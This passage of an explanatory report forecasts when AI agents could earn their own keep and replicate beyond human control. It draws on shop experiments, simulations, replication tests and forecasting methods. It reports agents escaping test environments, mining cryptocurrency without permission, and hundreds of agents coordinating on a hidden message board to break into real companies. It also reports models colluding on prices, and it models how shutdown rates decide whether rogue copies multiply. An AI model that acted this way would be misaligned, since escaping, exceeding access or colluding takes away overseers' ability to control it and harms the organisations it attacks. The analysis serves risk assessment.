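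The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When an employee asked why it gave staff a 25% discount when 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius accepted the criticism and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

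Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 and added shops in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to new procedures. The AI shopkeeper, Claudius, now had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which made its quotes higher and slower but more realistic. It could also see what it had paid for each item at all times.

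A second agent, which acted as the shop's chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 but gave the shortfall as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money despite this agent.

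The improvement is real, but its cause is hard to identify. Over the same months, Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions, and the staff who bought from Claudius had begun to tire of pressing it for deals. When Anthropic handed the agent to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, the reporters found new ways to get things for free.

Selling snacks at a positive margin also falls far short of self-funding. Anthropic's account lists no charge to the shop for running Claude. Nearly all the customers worked in the offices where the machines stood, so Claudius did not have to find a market. It could not pay suppliers itself, because Anthropic wanted a human to check every purchase. People delivered the goods and stacked the shelves.

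Employees also caught the business's legal mistakes. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of a large quantity of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered a staff member a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Without colleagues to warn it, an agent might not have learned of either law until a regulator intervened.

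By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). The AI agents running them can ask Andon Labs to order goods or restock a machine, and the company can charge them a fee. If the fee reflects the cost of the work, an agent's accounts give a better indication of whether it could survive without a sponsor. A trial of self-funding would also need to charge the agent the cost of computing, bookkeeping, legal advice and the use of somebody's bank account.

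### Simulated shops and freelance work

Simulations let researchers compare models under the same conditions. In Andon Labs's Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Epoch AI explains that the agent must deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds, and that its score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

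In an August 2026 version of a vending simulation, three models ran competing machines on a busy street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a price floor and then undercut it. Claude Opus 5 came out ahead, with $11,182 on average.

Whether that would support an agent depends on its computing bill. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary of the benchmark, gives the starting balance as $500. If the competition started from the same sum, Opus 5 gained about $10,700, or $29 a day. Qu and colleagues cite a cost of $1 an hour for running some agents, which would use up $24 of the daily $29.

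The same summary gives an agent's output as 60 to 100 million tokens a year and mentions a charge of $100 per million, or $6,000 to $10,000 a year. Opus 5 earned a comfortable surplus if the final balance already includes a charge of this size, and came close to breaking even if it does not. In either case, it was selling in a market where the sellers discussed prices with each other, which is illegal in many countries.

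The simulation supplies the shop, the bank account and the customers, and requires no physical work. But nobody steps in to help an agent that becomes confused. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* describes a simulated run in which the agent had no sales for ten days and decided to close the business. It then noticed that its account was still being charged a $2 fee, drafted a report of financial crime to the FBI and refused to continue. A real agent without a sponsor gets only one run, whereas an average over five simulated runs can look good even if one of them ends this way.

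Freelance work is a more obvious way for an agent to earn money, since customers already pay for it over the internet. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, gave agents 240 projects of the kind freelancers are paid to do, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the results. At its launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That result is a year old and predates much stronger models, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do today. The test also gave each agent its brief and files, so the agent did not have to win the job against human bidders, prove its identity to the platform or collect the payment.

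### Agents that hold cryptocurrency

Agents in RepliBench struggled with the identity checks of financial companies. Cryptocurrency avoids part of this problem because anyone can create an account and move money without registering. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026; University of Bern, 2026) reviews research on combining cryptocurrency and AI for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a group of university and industry researchers.

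Allen and colleagues list as a misconception the idea that a wallet allows an agent to "survive" on its own. They distinguish intelligence autonomy, which an agent has when it acts on its own perception and learning, from execution autonomy, which it has when nobody can tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet only lets the agent pay without asking a person each time, and provides neither kind of autonomy.

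Agents mostly pay each other in stablecoins, tokens whose value follows the dollar. Circle and Tether, which issue the largest stablecoins, can freeze tokens at the request of authorities and have done so. An agent could hold Bitcoin instead, but then the value of its savings would fluctuate against the bills it owes in dollars. Financial regulation applies mainly where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, so an agent would face it whenever a supplier wanted ordinary money.

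Allen and colleagues take seriously the long-term risk of "unstoppable autonomous agents", their term for agents that nobody can shut down, whether someone launches them for that purpose or they escape. If such an agent ran on decentralised infrastructure, where many independent owners rent out their machines, no single party could intervene. It would also be unclear whom the law should hold responsible. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) proposes adding kill switches to agents and extending existing fraud-detection systems to look for rogue ones.

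The review's account of replication is out of date. It calls copying onto external machines "out of reach" based on the 2025 RepliBench results. Air and colleagues had already reported working copies on other machines in May 2026, although their targets were easy.

A second IC3 paper surveyed more than 1,900 projects and found no clear evidence on most platforms that agents executed trades autonomously, according to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence*. The tokens of these platforms had a combined value of more than $3 billion. Token holders together lost $191.7 million, and the top 1% took 81.4% of the gains. The market value of an "AI agent" token is therefore not a measure of agent income, since buyers may be betting that others will pay more for the token.

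An agent that stole money would not need to find willing customers. Anthropic tested in simulation whether models could find exploitable flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. *Anthropic Can Now Crack Smart Contracts*, a summary by the security company AnChain.AI, reports that a scan of 2,849 recent contracts found two new flaws worth about $3,694, and that running GPT-5 for the scan cost about $3,476. That leaves a surplus of $218, or 6%, before the cost of converting stolen tokens into usable money. The surplus also depends on only two flaws. If flaws turn up at random at that rate, about one such scan in seven would find none and lose the full $3,476.

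The margin may widen, because the median cost of a successful exploit fell by about 70% between model generations, according to the same summary. But defenders can run the same scans before they publish a contract, which would leave fewer flaws to find.

### What a copy has to earn

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) considers what might happen if AI agents could earn enough to multiply. In this scenario, the agents start with leaked, stolen or published weights. They earn money largely through crime, such as email fraud against businesses, and spend it on GPUs, which they run in many small, hidden clusters. METR estimated their income by assuming they win a share of an existing criminal market, then considered how much computing that income could buy. It found no decisive barrier to the agents growing into a population that could do the work of thousands or even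 millions of people.

This conclusion depends on three assumptions that no published trial has tested: that the agents can take business from human criminals without driving down the returns, that sellers will supply the GPUs, and that the authorities will fail to find most of the clusters. A simple calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on the third assumption.

Suppose a copy earns *w* dollars a day and costs *c* dollars a day to run. Each day it has a probability *h* of being shut down, so it lasts 1/*h* days on average. Over its life it saves (*w* − *c*)/*h* dollars. If a new copy costs *K* dollars to start, the number of successors that each copy can fund is

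R = (*w* − *c*)/(*hK*).

The population grows on average if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With invented values of *w* = $60, *c* = $48 and *K* = $200, each copy saves $12 a day.

| Daily chance of shutdown | Average life | Savings over that life | Successors funded (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 days | $600 | 3 |
| 6% | 17 days | $200 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 days | $120 | 0.6 |

In this example, the copies are equally good at their work in every row, so the shutdown rate alone determines whether they multiply or die out. A hosting company that closed fraudulent accounts after ten days instead of fifty would stop them, even if it never noticed that its customers were AI systems.

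Small changes in income also matter, because the margin is thin. If competition pushes earnings from $60 to $52 a day, a fall of 13%, the surplus drops by two thirds and R at a 2% shutdown rate falls from 3 to 1. Copies of one model are likely to compete with each other, since they have the same skills and look for the same jobs, so R could start above 1 and fall as the population grows. A single mistake can also be expensive. According to CBS News, an Anthropic employee talked Claudius out of $200 by claiming that it had promised him a discount. A copy in the example would need nearly 17 days to save that much.

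The formula overestimates R because it counts every dollar saved, including money held by copies that are shut down before they reach the $200 needed to fund another. At $12 a day, saving $200 takes 17 days, and at a 10% shutdown rate only about one in six copies runs that long. If a copy's savings are lost when it is shut down, R falls from 3 to about 2.5 at the lower shutdown rate and from 0.6 to about 0.2 at the higher one. Copies could avoid most of this loss by pooling their money, as Dogariu and Pouwelse's video servers do.

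Shutdowns may not be independent, either. If a hosting company finds a pattern that identifies one copy, it can close the accounts of all the others on the same day. A population with an average R of 3 could still disappear that way. Copies that use different hosts and models would be safer but harder to set up.

Agents that steal their computing hardly need an income, but they face owners who want their machines back.

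### Unauthorised acts by laboratory agents

The incident closest to self-funding involved an experimental agent from researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. In a December 2025 study, the researchers said that the agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, Live Science reports. Mining is probably the simplest way for an agent to earn money, because it turns computing power directly into income and requires no customers. But it can support an agent only if the coins are worth more than the computing used to mine them, and this agent was not paying for its computing. The incident is evidence that an agent may look for resources nobody told it to acquire, but not that this one could have covered its costs.

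The incidents of 2026 involved more agents and had real victims. In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. After investigating, METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

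Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained access to real systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. The models compromised three organisations. One model uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems before it was removed, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026). Anthropic calls the breaches a failure of containment and contrasts them with the OpenAI case, in which the models used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated environment.

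None of this was self-sustaining replication. The agents ran on computers that the companies or their partners paid for, and the companies could stop them by ending the test. The malware on the 15 systems was a small program that a model had written, not a copy of the model. No agent is known to have earned money from the attacks or set up a working copy of itself that kept running after the test. The incidents therefore do not reach the milestones of paying for rented computing from earnings or spreading in the wild.

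These incidents should still affect a forecast. The agents broke into real organisations' systems, and their developers had not meant them to leave the test. Palisade's experiments had left reasonable doubt that agents could do this, because the researchers planted the weaknesses and ordered the attack. The 700 agents also coordinated on a scale that no replication test has tried. A forecaster who had treated breaking into real systems as the main obstacle should now give it less weight, and give more to earning income and surviving discovery.

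The time it took to find the incidents is relevant to the detection date. Anthropic found the first three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts. In August, the company found a fourth incident among them, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The company took around seven months to discover the January incident even though it had a written record of everything the agent did, which nobody would have for an agent running on a stranger's server.

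### How ordinary malware spreads and disappears

Kimwolf and Mirai, two pieces of malware that took over household devices, are the best precedents for spread in the wild. Neither used AI to spread. Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, which shows that software can reach a huge number of machines without their owners' consent and that badly protected hardware is plentiful, at least for a program small enough to run on it.

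La Nouvelle Tribune reports, from Anthropic's study of household devices, that when an internet provider quarantined customers infected with the Mirai malware, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when customers were not notified. Most infections therefore ended even where the provider did nothing, probably in part because Mirai stays in a device's working memory and restarting the device removes it.

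If the infections disappeared at a steady rate, these figures correspond to a daily shutdown probability of about 9% without notification and 17% with quarantine. Both are well above the 6% at which the invented population breaks even. But a replicator on hijacked devices doesn't have to save up for its successors, only set them up before it is shut down. Anthropic estimates that Qwen3.5-9B would take 28 to 51 hours to set up each one. A copy that depended on a single device would last about 11 days without notification, long enough for five to nine successors, and about six days under quarantine, long enough for three to five. These counts are upper limits because they assume that the copy works without a break, always has a target and never fails.

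A model spread over several devices is much more fragile. In Anthropic's demonstration with Gemma4-26B, each of the 15 television boxes held two of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, so losing one box would stop the model. If each box has a 9% chance of being cleaned on a given day, the chance that all 15 survive the day is about 24%. The model would need at least 71 hours to set up a successor, and the chance of keeping every box for that long is between 1% and 2%. Spare boxes holding the same layers would improve the odds, but each copy would need more devices and more traffic between them.

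Mirai's clean-up rates may not apply to an AI replicator. One that saved itself to permanent storage would survive a restart, and Anthropic notes that defenders would have no central point to switch off. Anthropic also expects AI replicators to adapt to unfamiliar devices, so a fix that works on one copy might not work on the next. However, their size makes them easier to detect. The model that Palisade's agents copied took up about 119 gigabytes, and experts told Live Science that moving files that large around a monitored company network would attract attention. Smaller models are easier to hide, but in Anthropic's tests they could not yet complete the sequence on their own.

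## Turning test results into dates

A test result describes one model at one time. To get a capability date from it, a forecaster has to assume how quickly models will improve, and that assumption can move the date by years. The forecaster can extrapolate success rates or the length of tasks that models complete, or estimate when a good enough model will fit on cheap hardware. An event date also requires estimating whether anyone will try, whether the copies will survive and whether somebody will notice.

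### Extending a curve of success rates

In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4 set up a working copy in 6% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 81%. A straight line through these two points would pass 100% within three months, which is impossible. Forecasters avoid this by converting each success rate *p* to log-odds:

L = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 5% has log-odds of −2.94, and a rate of 95% has log-odds of 2.94. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve when plotted as a percentage, steepest around 50% and nearly flat as it approaches 100%.

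On the log-odds scale, 6% is −2.75 and 81% is 1.45, a rise of 4.2 units. An expert quoted by Live Science said the rise happened "within 12 months", which would make the pace 4.2 units a year. A success rate of 95% is 1.5 units higher than 81%, so at that pace it would take a little over four more months to reach.

However, Anthropic released the two models only nine months apart, which makes the pace about 5.6 units a year and the wait closer to three months. Both calculations give May or June 2026 as the date for reaching 95%. Running Palisade's test on a later Claude model would show whether they were right.

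A line fits any two points perfectly, so two points can't show whether the trend is linear. Air and colleagues tested a third model, Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and succeeded in 16% of runs. The pace was a little over 2 units a year between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, then about 12 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Success would reach 95% six weeks after Opus 4.6 if the faster pace continues, or eight months after if the slower one does. Each model also had fewer than 40 usable runs, so from sampling error alone, the overall pace could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 8 units a year.

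OpenAI's models are even harder to plot because GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, and the log-odds of 0% is minus infinity. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each count, which puts GPT-5 at about 1% and GPT-5.1 at 0.6%. The newer model then looks worse only because Palisade ran it more often.

The end of the curve may depend on one technical obstacle. Opus 4.6 failed in seven runs, and in five of them it started the new model but never got an answer from it. Fixing that step would raise its success rate to 94% without any general improvement in ability.

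A more serious problem is that the line predicts success only on Palisade's test, where the targets were easy. Suppose log-odds measure a model's ability minus the difficulty of the task, and a well-defended server is 5 units harder than Palisade's. Opus 4.6 would succeed there about 3% of the time. At 5.6 units a year, models would need another 11 months to reach 81%. If the server were 10 units harder, they would need 21 months. Palisade's results do not show how large this gap is, so they are not enough to predict when models could replicate against real defences, even with a precise measurement of the slope.

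In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that all measures of AI progress have a version of this problem. Measuring how fast AI is improving requires a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. He thinks no such scale exists for AI capability. A higher score is still usually evidence of a better model, but a straight line on a log-odds chart may be a product of the scale and might not continue.

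### Time horizons

METR's time horizons measure a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that the researchers recorded how long people with suitable expertise took to do a varied set of software and reasoning tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. The human times predicted the models' success well. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

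*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50%. The model itself may finish a task much faster or slower than a person would.

If β is 1, the formula becomes *h*/(*h* + *t*). A model with a 16-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. The same model can therefore have a "horizon" of ten minutes or 16 hours, depending on the success rate required.

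Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the length of tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. It gives lengths of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year after that. Between these examples, the doubling time was 2.7 months in the first year and four months in the second, so the pace depends on which models one picks. Anthropic also acknowledges that the apparent exponential may turn out to be an S-curve, although it considers a stall unlikely.

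#### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what the test tasks could measure. METR considers higher estimates unreliable. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time requires tasks that the model often fails, and METR had few that were long enough.

Suppose the longest tasks in a test take 16 hours and β is 1. A model with a 32-hour horizon should complete 67% of them, and one with a 64-hour horizon should complete 80%. On ten such tasks, the first model should complete about seven and the second eight. One lucky success could therefore double the measured horizon and move a forecast by four months.

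METR published new measurements in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that this progress is also becoming more difficult to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates take people much longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful.

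This difference matters more for self-funding than for copying. A program can check whether a copy answers requests, and developers can train models on tasks with automatic checks. It may take months to find out whether a business decision was good.

#### Choosing the horizon that replication needs

A replication forecast based on time horizons requires an estimate of how long a skilled person would take to do the whole job. Palisade timed its agents but did not time people. If Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon and β is 1, its 81% success rate would correspond to a task that takes a person about 2.8 hours. By the same formula, Sonnet 3.7, whose horizon is an hour and a half, would succeed about 35% of the time, but Opus 4, a newer and larger model, succeeded only 6% of the time. Setting up a model on an unfamiliar machine evidently takes particular skills that a general time horizon does not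 capture.

The forecaster also has to choose a success rate. Even 10% may be enough for an agent that can keep trying, but one that loses its account at the first mistake may need 95% or more.

Supporting a population of copies for a long period is harder to express as a task length. If it resembles a project that would take a person a month, agents would need a horizon of about 170 working hours. But agents can divide up a project and leave notes for their successors, as they did in Anthropic's experiments, so a month of operation may not require a month-long horizon.

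The table projects dates from horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and four hours at 80% in April 2026, with both doubling every four months. The last column assumes that horizons are 33 times shorter on real work.

| Length of task for a person | 50% success | 80% success | 80% success on real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | Autumn 2026 | Spring 2027 | Early 2029 |
| A working month (170 hours) | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
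| A working year (2,000 hours) | Summer 2028 | Spring 2029 | End of 2030 |

Every date in the table uses the same doubling time. The four-year spread comes entirely from the choice of task length, reliability and setting.

#### Success rates on real research work

The factor of 33 comes from the technology writer Ramez Naam. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures on work inside AI companies. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure.

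Part of the gap comes from whose working speed the estimates assume. METR's task lengths are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, a gap of about threefold would remain, which would delay the dates in the table by six or seven months, compared with 20 months for the full factor of 33.

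OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that from March to October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. On the log-odds scale, these rates rose by about 1.8 and 2.2 units a year, roughly a third of the pace in Palisade's test. If the log-odds for two-to-four-hour tasks keep rising at the same pace, the success rate will reach 80% in the late summer of 2027 and 95% in mid-2028.

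A forecaster can also fit METR's formula to these four numbers, taking the middle of each band as the task length. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, a pace at which doubling would take more than a year and a half. The fit is crude, with only two bands per month, but it suggests why Naam, who uses the 80% horizon, sees much slower progress than people who quote the 50% one. Agents are now more likely to succeed at long tasks but still fail unpredictably at short ones.

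The rates also vary greatly with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT.

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
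| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% |

The last row is the closest to replication, since a copy has to run on its new machine. But OpenAI's engineers write new code for very large systems, whereas the agents in the replication tests mostly installed existing programs. The 25% therefore underestimates how often an agent can set up a copy. It is a better guide to how often an agent succeeds when standard software does not work and it has to write its own.

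OpenAI warns that the rise in the success rate since March may not come only from better models, because researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Researchers might stop delegating tasks that agents keep failing, which would raise the rate, or try harder ones as agents improve, which would lower it.

### When small models fit on cheap devices

Anthropic's October 2026 study of household devices instead bases its forecast on two model sizes. The first is the size of the smallest model that can carry out the whole replication sequence, which should shrink as models improve. The second is the size of the largest model that cheap devices can hold, which should grow as hardware improves. La Nouvelle Tribune quotes Anthropic as calling these the floor and the ceiling. The capability date arrives when the floor falls below the ceiling, because a model that fits on the devices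 can then replicate across them.

In October, GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, was still far larger than the 26-billion-parameter model that ran on the linked TV boxes. Anthropic extrapolated from the past improvement of models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score of general ability. The company projected that a model in the 30-billion-parameter class could be capable enough by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

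Parameter counts make the projection look less plausible than it is. To get from 744 billion parameters to 30 billion in the eleven weeks between the report and the end of the year, the smallest capable model would have to halve in size about every 17 days. But 744 billion, the size of GLM-5.2, is only an upper limit on the starting point. The true minimum was somewhere between the small models that failed and GLM-5.2, and no open-weight model between those sizes succeeded in Anthropic's test.

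Index points are a better way to examine the date. According to iXBT's report, Epoch estimates recent frontier progress at 14 points a year, and OpenAI's own version of the estimate is 16.4. If small models improve at 14 points a year, they gain only about three points in eleven weeks, so Anthropic's date is right only if the best of them were already within about three points of the necessary level in October. If that level is five points higher than Anthropic thinks, the date moves to the spring of 2027. An error that large would not be surprising, because the estimate of the necessary level depends heavily on one model's success.

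The index may also measure the skills needed for replication poorly. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, which compiles the index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest index scores. A small model could reach GLM-5.2's score and still get stuck on an unfamiliar television box.

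The hardware, like the missing passwords, makes the projection optimistic. Tom's Hardware notes that the TV boxes had 4 GB of memory each, which is a lot for such cheap devices, so ordinary ones may only have room for smaller models.

As of late November 2026, no one is known to have rerun the eight-device test with a newer small model, so the projection remains untested. The indirect evidence is mixed. Two findings support the projection. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B, which is within the size limit, copied itself in 33% of runs as early as May, although on a data-centre GPU. METR also found that progress continues on tasks with automatic checks. Epoch's results on real work count against the projection.

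A forecaster could reasonably say that a small model will probably pass Anthropic's test during 2027, with a substantial chance that one passes by the end of 2026. These dates are for when a model becomes able to replicate across devices without passwords. Replication across protected devices could come much later.

### Breaking an event into steps

The date when AI systems gain a capability is only the first part of a forecast about the world. A forecaster can estimate the rest by decomposition, which means listing what else has to happen, estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the probabilities.

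If an event requires five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. But the steps may not be independent. If one weakness in the agent would make all five fail together, and otherwise all five succeed, the chance is 80%. If exactly one step fails every time, and each is equally likely to fail, the chance is zero. The same five estimates are therefore compatible with any overall chance from 0% to 80%.

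Estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded avoids this ambiguity. In Palisade's tests of Opus 4.5, after breaking in, the agent copied the weights in 86% of runs. It started the new model in 81% of those, and the model answered in 23% of the runs that got that far. Multiplying the three rates gives 16%, which matches the success rate Palisade observed. This method works whether or not the steps are independent.

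Lists of steps usually describe one route, and there may be others. A criminal might release an open-weight agent deliberately, a researcher might lose control of a test, or a company's agent might get out while pursuing some other goal. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of the steps on one route and forgets the other routes will get an overall probability that is too low. If three routes each have a 33% chance of working and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 70%. If the same defence would stop all three, that chance stays near 33%.

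#### A worked example

One event to forecast is "an AI system replicates onto 50 or more devices before 2030". In this example, the forecast resolves as yes only if the replication happens outside any test, no person directs the copying, and a credible organisation reports it before the deadline. The probabilities below are illustrative, and each assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Probability | What it covers |
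|---|---|---|
| Capable | 0.9 | Some available system could do it in time |
| Released or attempted | 0.7 | A person launches one, or an agent starts by itself |
| Sustained | 0.5 | The copies survive long enough to reach 50 devices |
| Detected and reported | 0.8 | A credible account appears before 2030 |

The product is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.252, or about 25%. Without the reporting step, the probability that the event happens is about 32%.

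Laboratory tests provide good evidence for the first of these factors, since agents already do much of the work under easy conditions. The unauthorised attacks of 2026 are relevant to the second. The third is mostly a guess. If each copy made another every 28 to 51 hours, the range Anthropic estimates for Qwen3.5-9B on TV boxes, a single copy would spread to 50 devices in one to two weeks. It is less clear whether enough copies would survive that long against owners and internet providers.

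The factors are multiplied, so raising any one of them by a tenth raises the total by a tenth. The most uncertain factors therefore add the most uncertainty to the total. The next table varies one factor at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Step | Plausible range | Total at the low end | Total at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 0.75 to 0.98 | 21% | 27% |
| Released or attempted | 0.4 to 0.9 | 14% | 32% |
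| Sustained | 0.2 to 0.8 | 10% | 40% |
| Detected and reported | 0.6 to 0.95 | 19% | 30% |

Another laboratory replication test could change the overall estimate by only a few percentage points, because capability is already likely. A study of how quickly hosting companies and internet providers remove unwanted agents could change it much more.

#### Ranges and simulation

Setting all four factors to their low values gives 4%, and setting them all to their high values gives 67%. These extremes exaggerate the uncertainty, since a forecaster is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction about every factor. A simulation gives a more realistic range by picking a random value for each factor from its range, multiplying the four values, and repeating this thousands of times. If all values within each range are equally likely and the factors are unrelated, the average is about 22%, and nine tenths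 of the results are between roughly 8% and 40%.

The forecaster should state the average, because the question has one yes-or-no outcome. The range shows how far the forecast could move as she learns more. The average here is below 25% because the ranges extend further below the original estimates than above them.

Correlation between the factors changes the result. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, agents are cheap and skilled, with a 0.9 chance of an attempt and a 0.7 chance that the copies last. In the other, the chances are 0.5 and 0.3. The averages are still 0.7 and 0.5, but the total rises from 25% to 28% because attempts are more likely in the future where copies are more likely to last. A simulation can account for this by choosing the future first, then the factors based on that future.

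A more detailed method simulates dates instead of multiplying probabilities. Each run draws an arrival date for the capability, a delay before someone tries to use it, the outcome of the attempt and a delay before anyone reports it. The forecast is the share of runs in which a successful attempt is reported before 2030. Unlike the simple product, this method accounts for how much time is left after the capability arrives. If it arrives in 2027, there may be time for several attempts, but if it arrives in late 2029, even a successful attempt may be reported too late to count.

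### Checking the model

Running a simulation more times does not correct errors in its assumptions. Forecasters can partly check those assumptions by backtesting, which means fitting the model to only the earlier results and comparing its predictions with the most recent ones.

The log-odds line fails this test on Palisade's own data. Fitted to Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, it predicts a success rate of about 25% for a model released in February 2026, but Opus 4.6 reached 81%. Forecasting from the line in November would have greatly underestimated the pace of progress, and extending the steep final stretch now could easily overestimate it.

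Extrapolations of time horizons have been similarly wrong. If Sonnet 3.7's time horizon of an hour and a half in March 2025 had doubled every seven months, it would have grown to about five hours a year later, but Opus 4.6 reached 12. A four-month doubling time gives exactly 12 hours, but this isn't a successful prediction, because people estimated that rate after seeing the recent models.

Forecasts of AI's effect on research were also too low. METR spent almost three months examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings in November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index of its models' capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks using AI in research caused most of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in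 2027* recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

This result calls for caution, partly because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR also says that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. The cause affects how long the acceleration might last, because spending has to stop accelerating eventually, whereas AI systems that speed up their own development could keep shortening the doubling time.

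Errors in the other direction are common too. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress from the AI Futures Project, included a curve of the length of tasks that AI systems could complete. Naam calculates that the curve overestimates this length more than a hundredfold for real research tasks. Mowshowitz considers METR's estimate of the research speed-up several months ahead of the scenario. Both may be right, because one compares task lengths and the other compares the pace of research. A backtest has to use the outcome being forecast, and replication in the wild has no past successes to test against.

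Even without past cases, a forecaster can test how sensitive the date is by changing one choice at a time, such as the starting model, the success threshold or the assumed difficulty of real targets. In the time-horizon table, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% delays every date by eight months. If a small, defensible change moves the date by years, the forecaster should give a wide range of dates.

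As a last check, somebody else should build a second model from different evidence, without seeing the first answer. Forecasts from METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index are not really independent, because both rely on benchmarks of checkable tasks. Naam notes that about five index points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so forecasters can convert one into the other. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely researchers and journalists use METR's chart. Several published forecasts may therefore agree only because they all depend on it.

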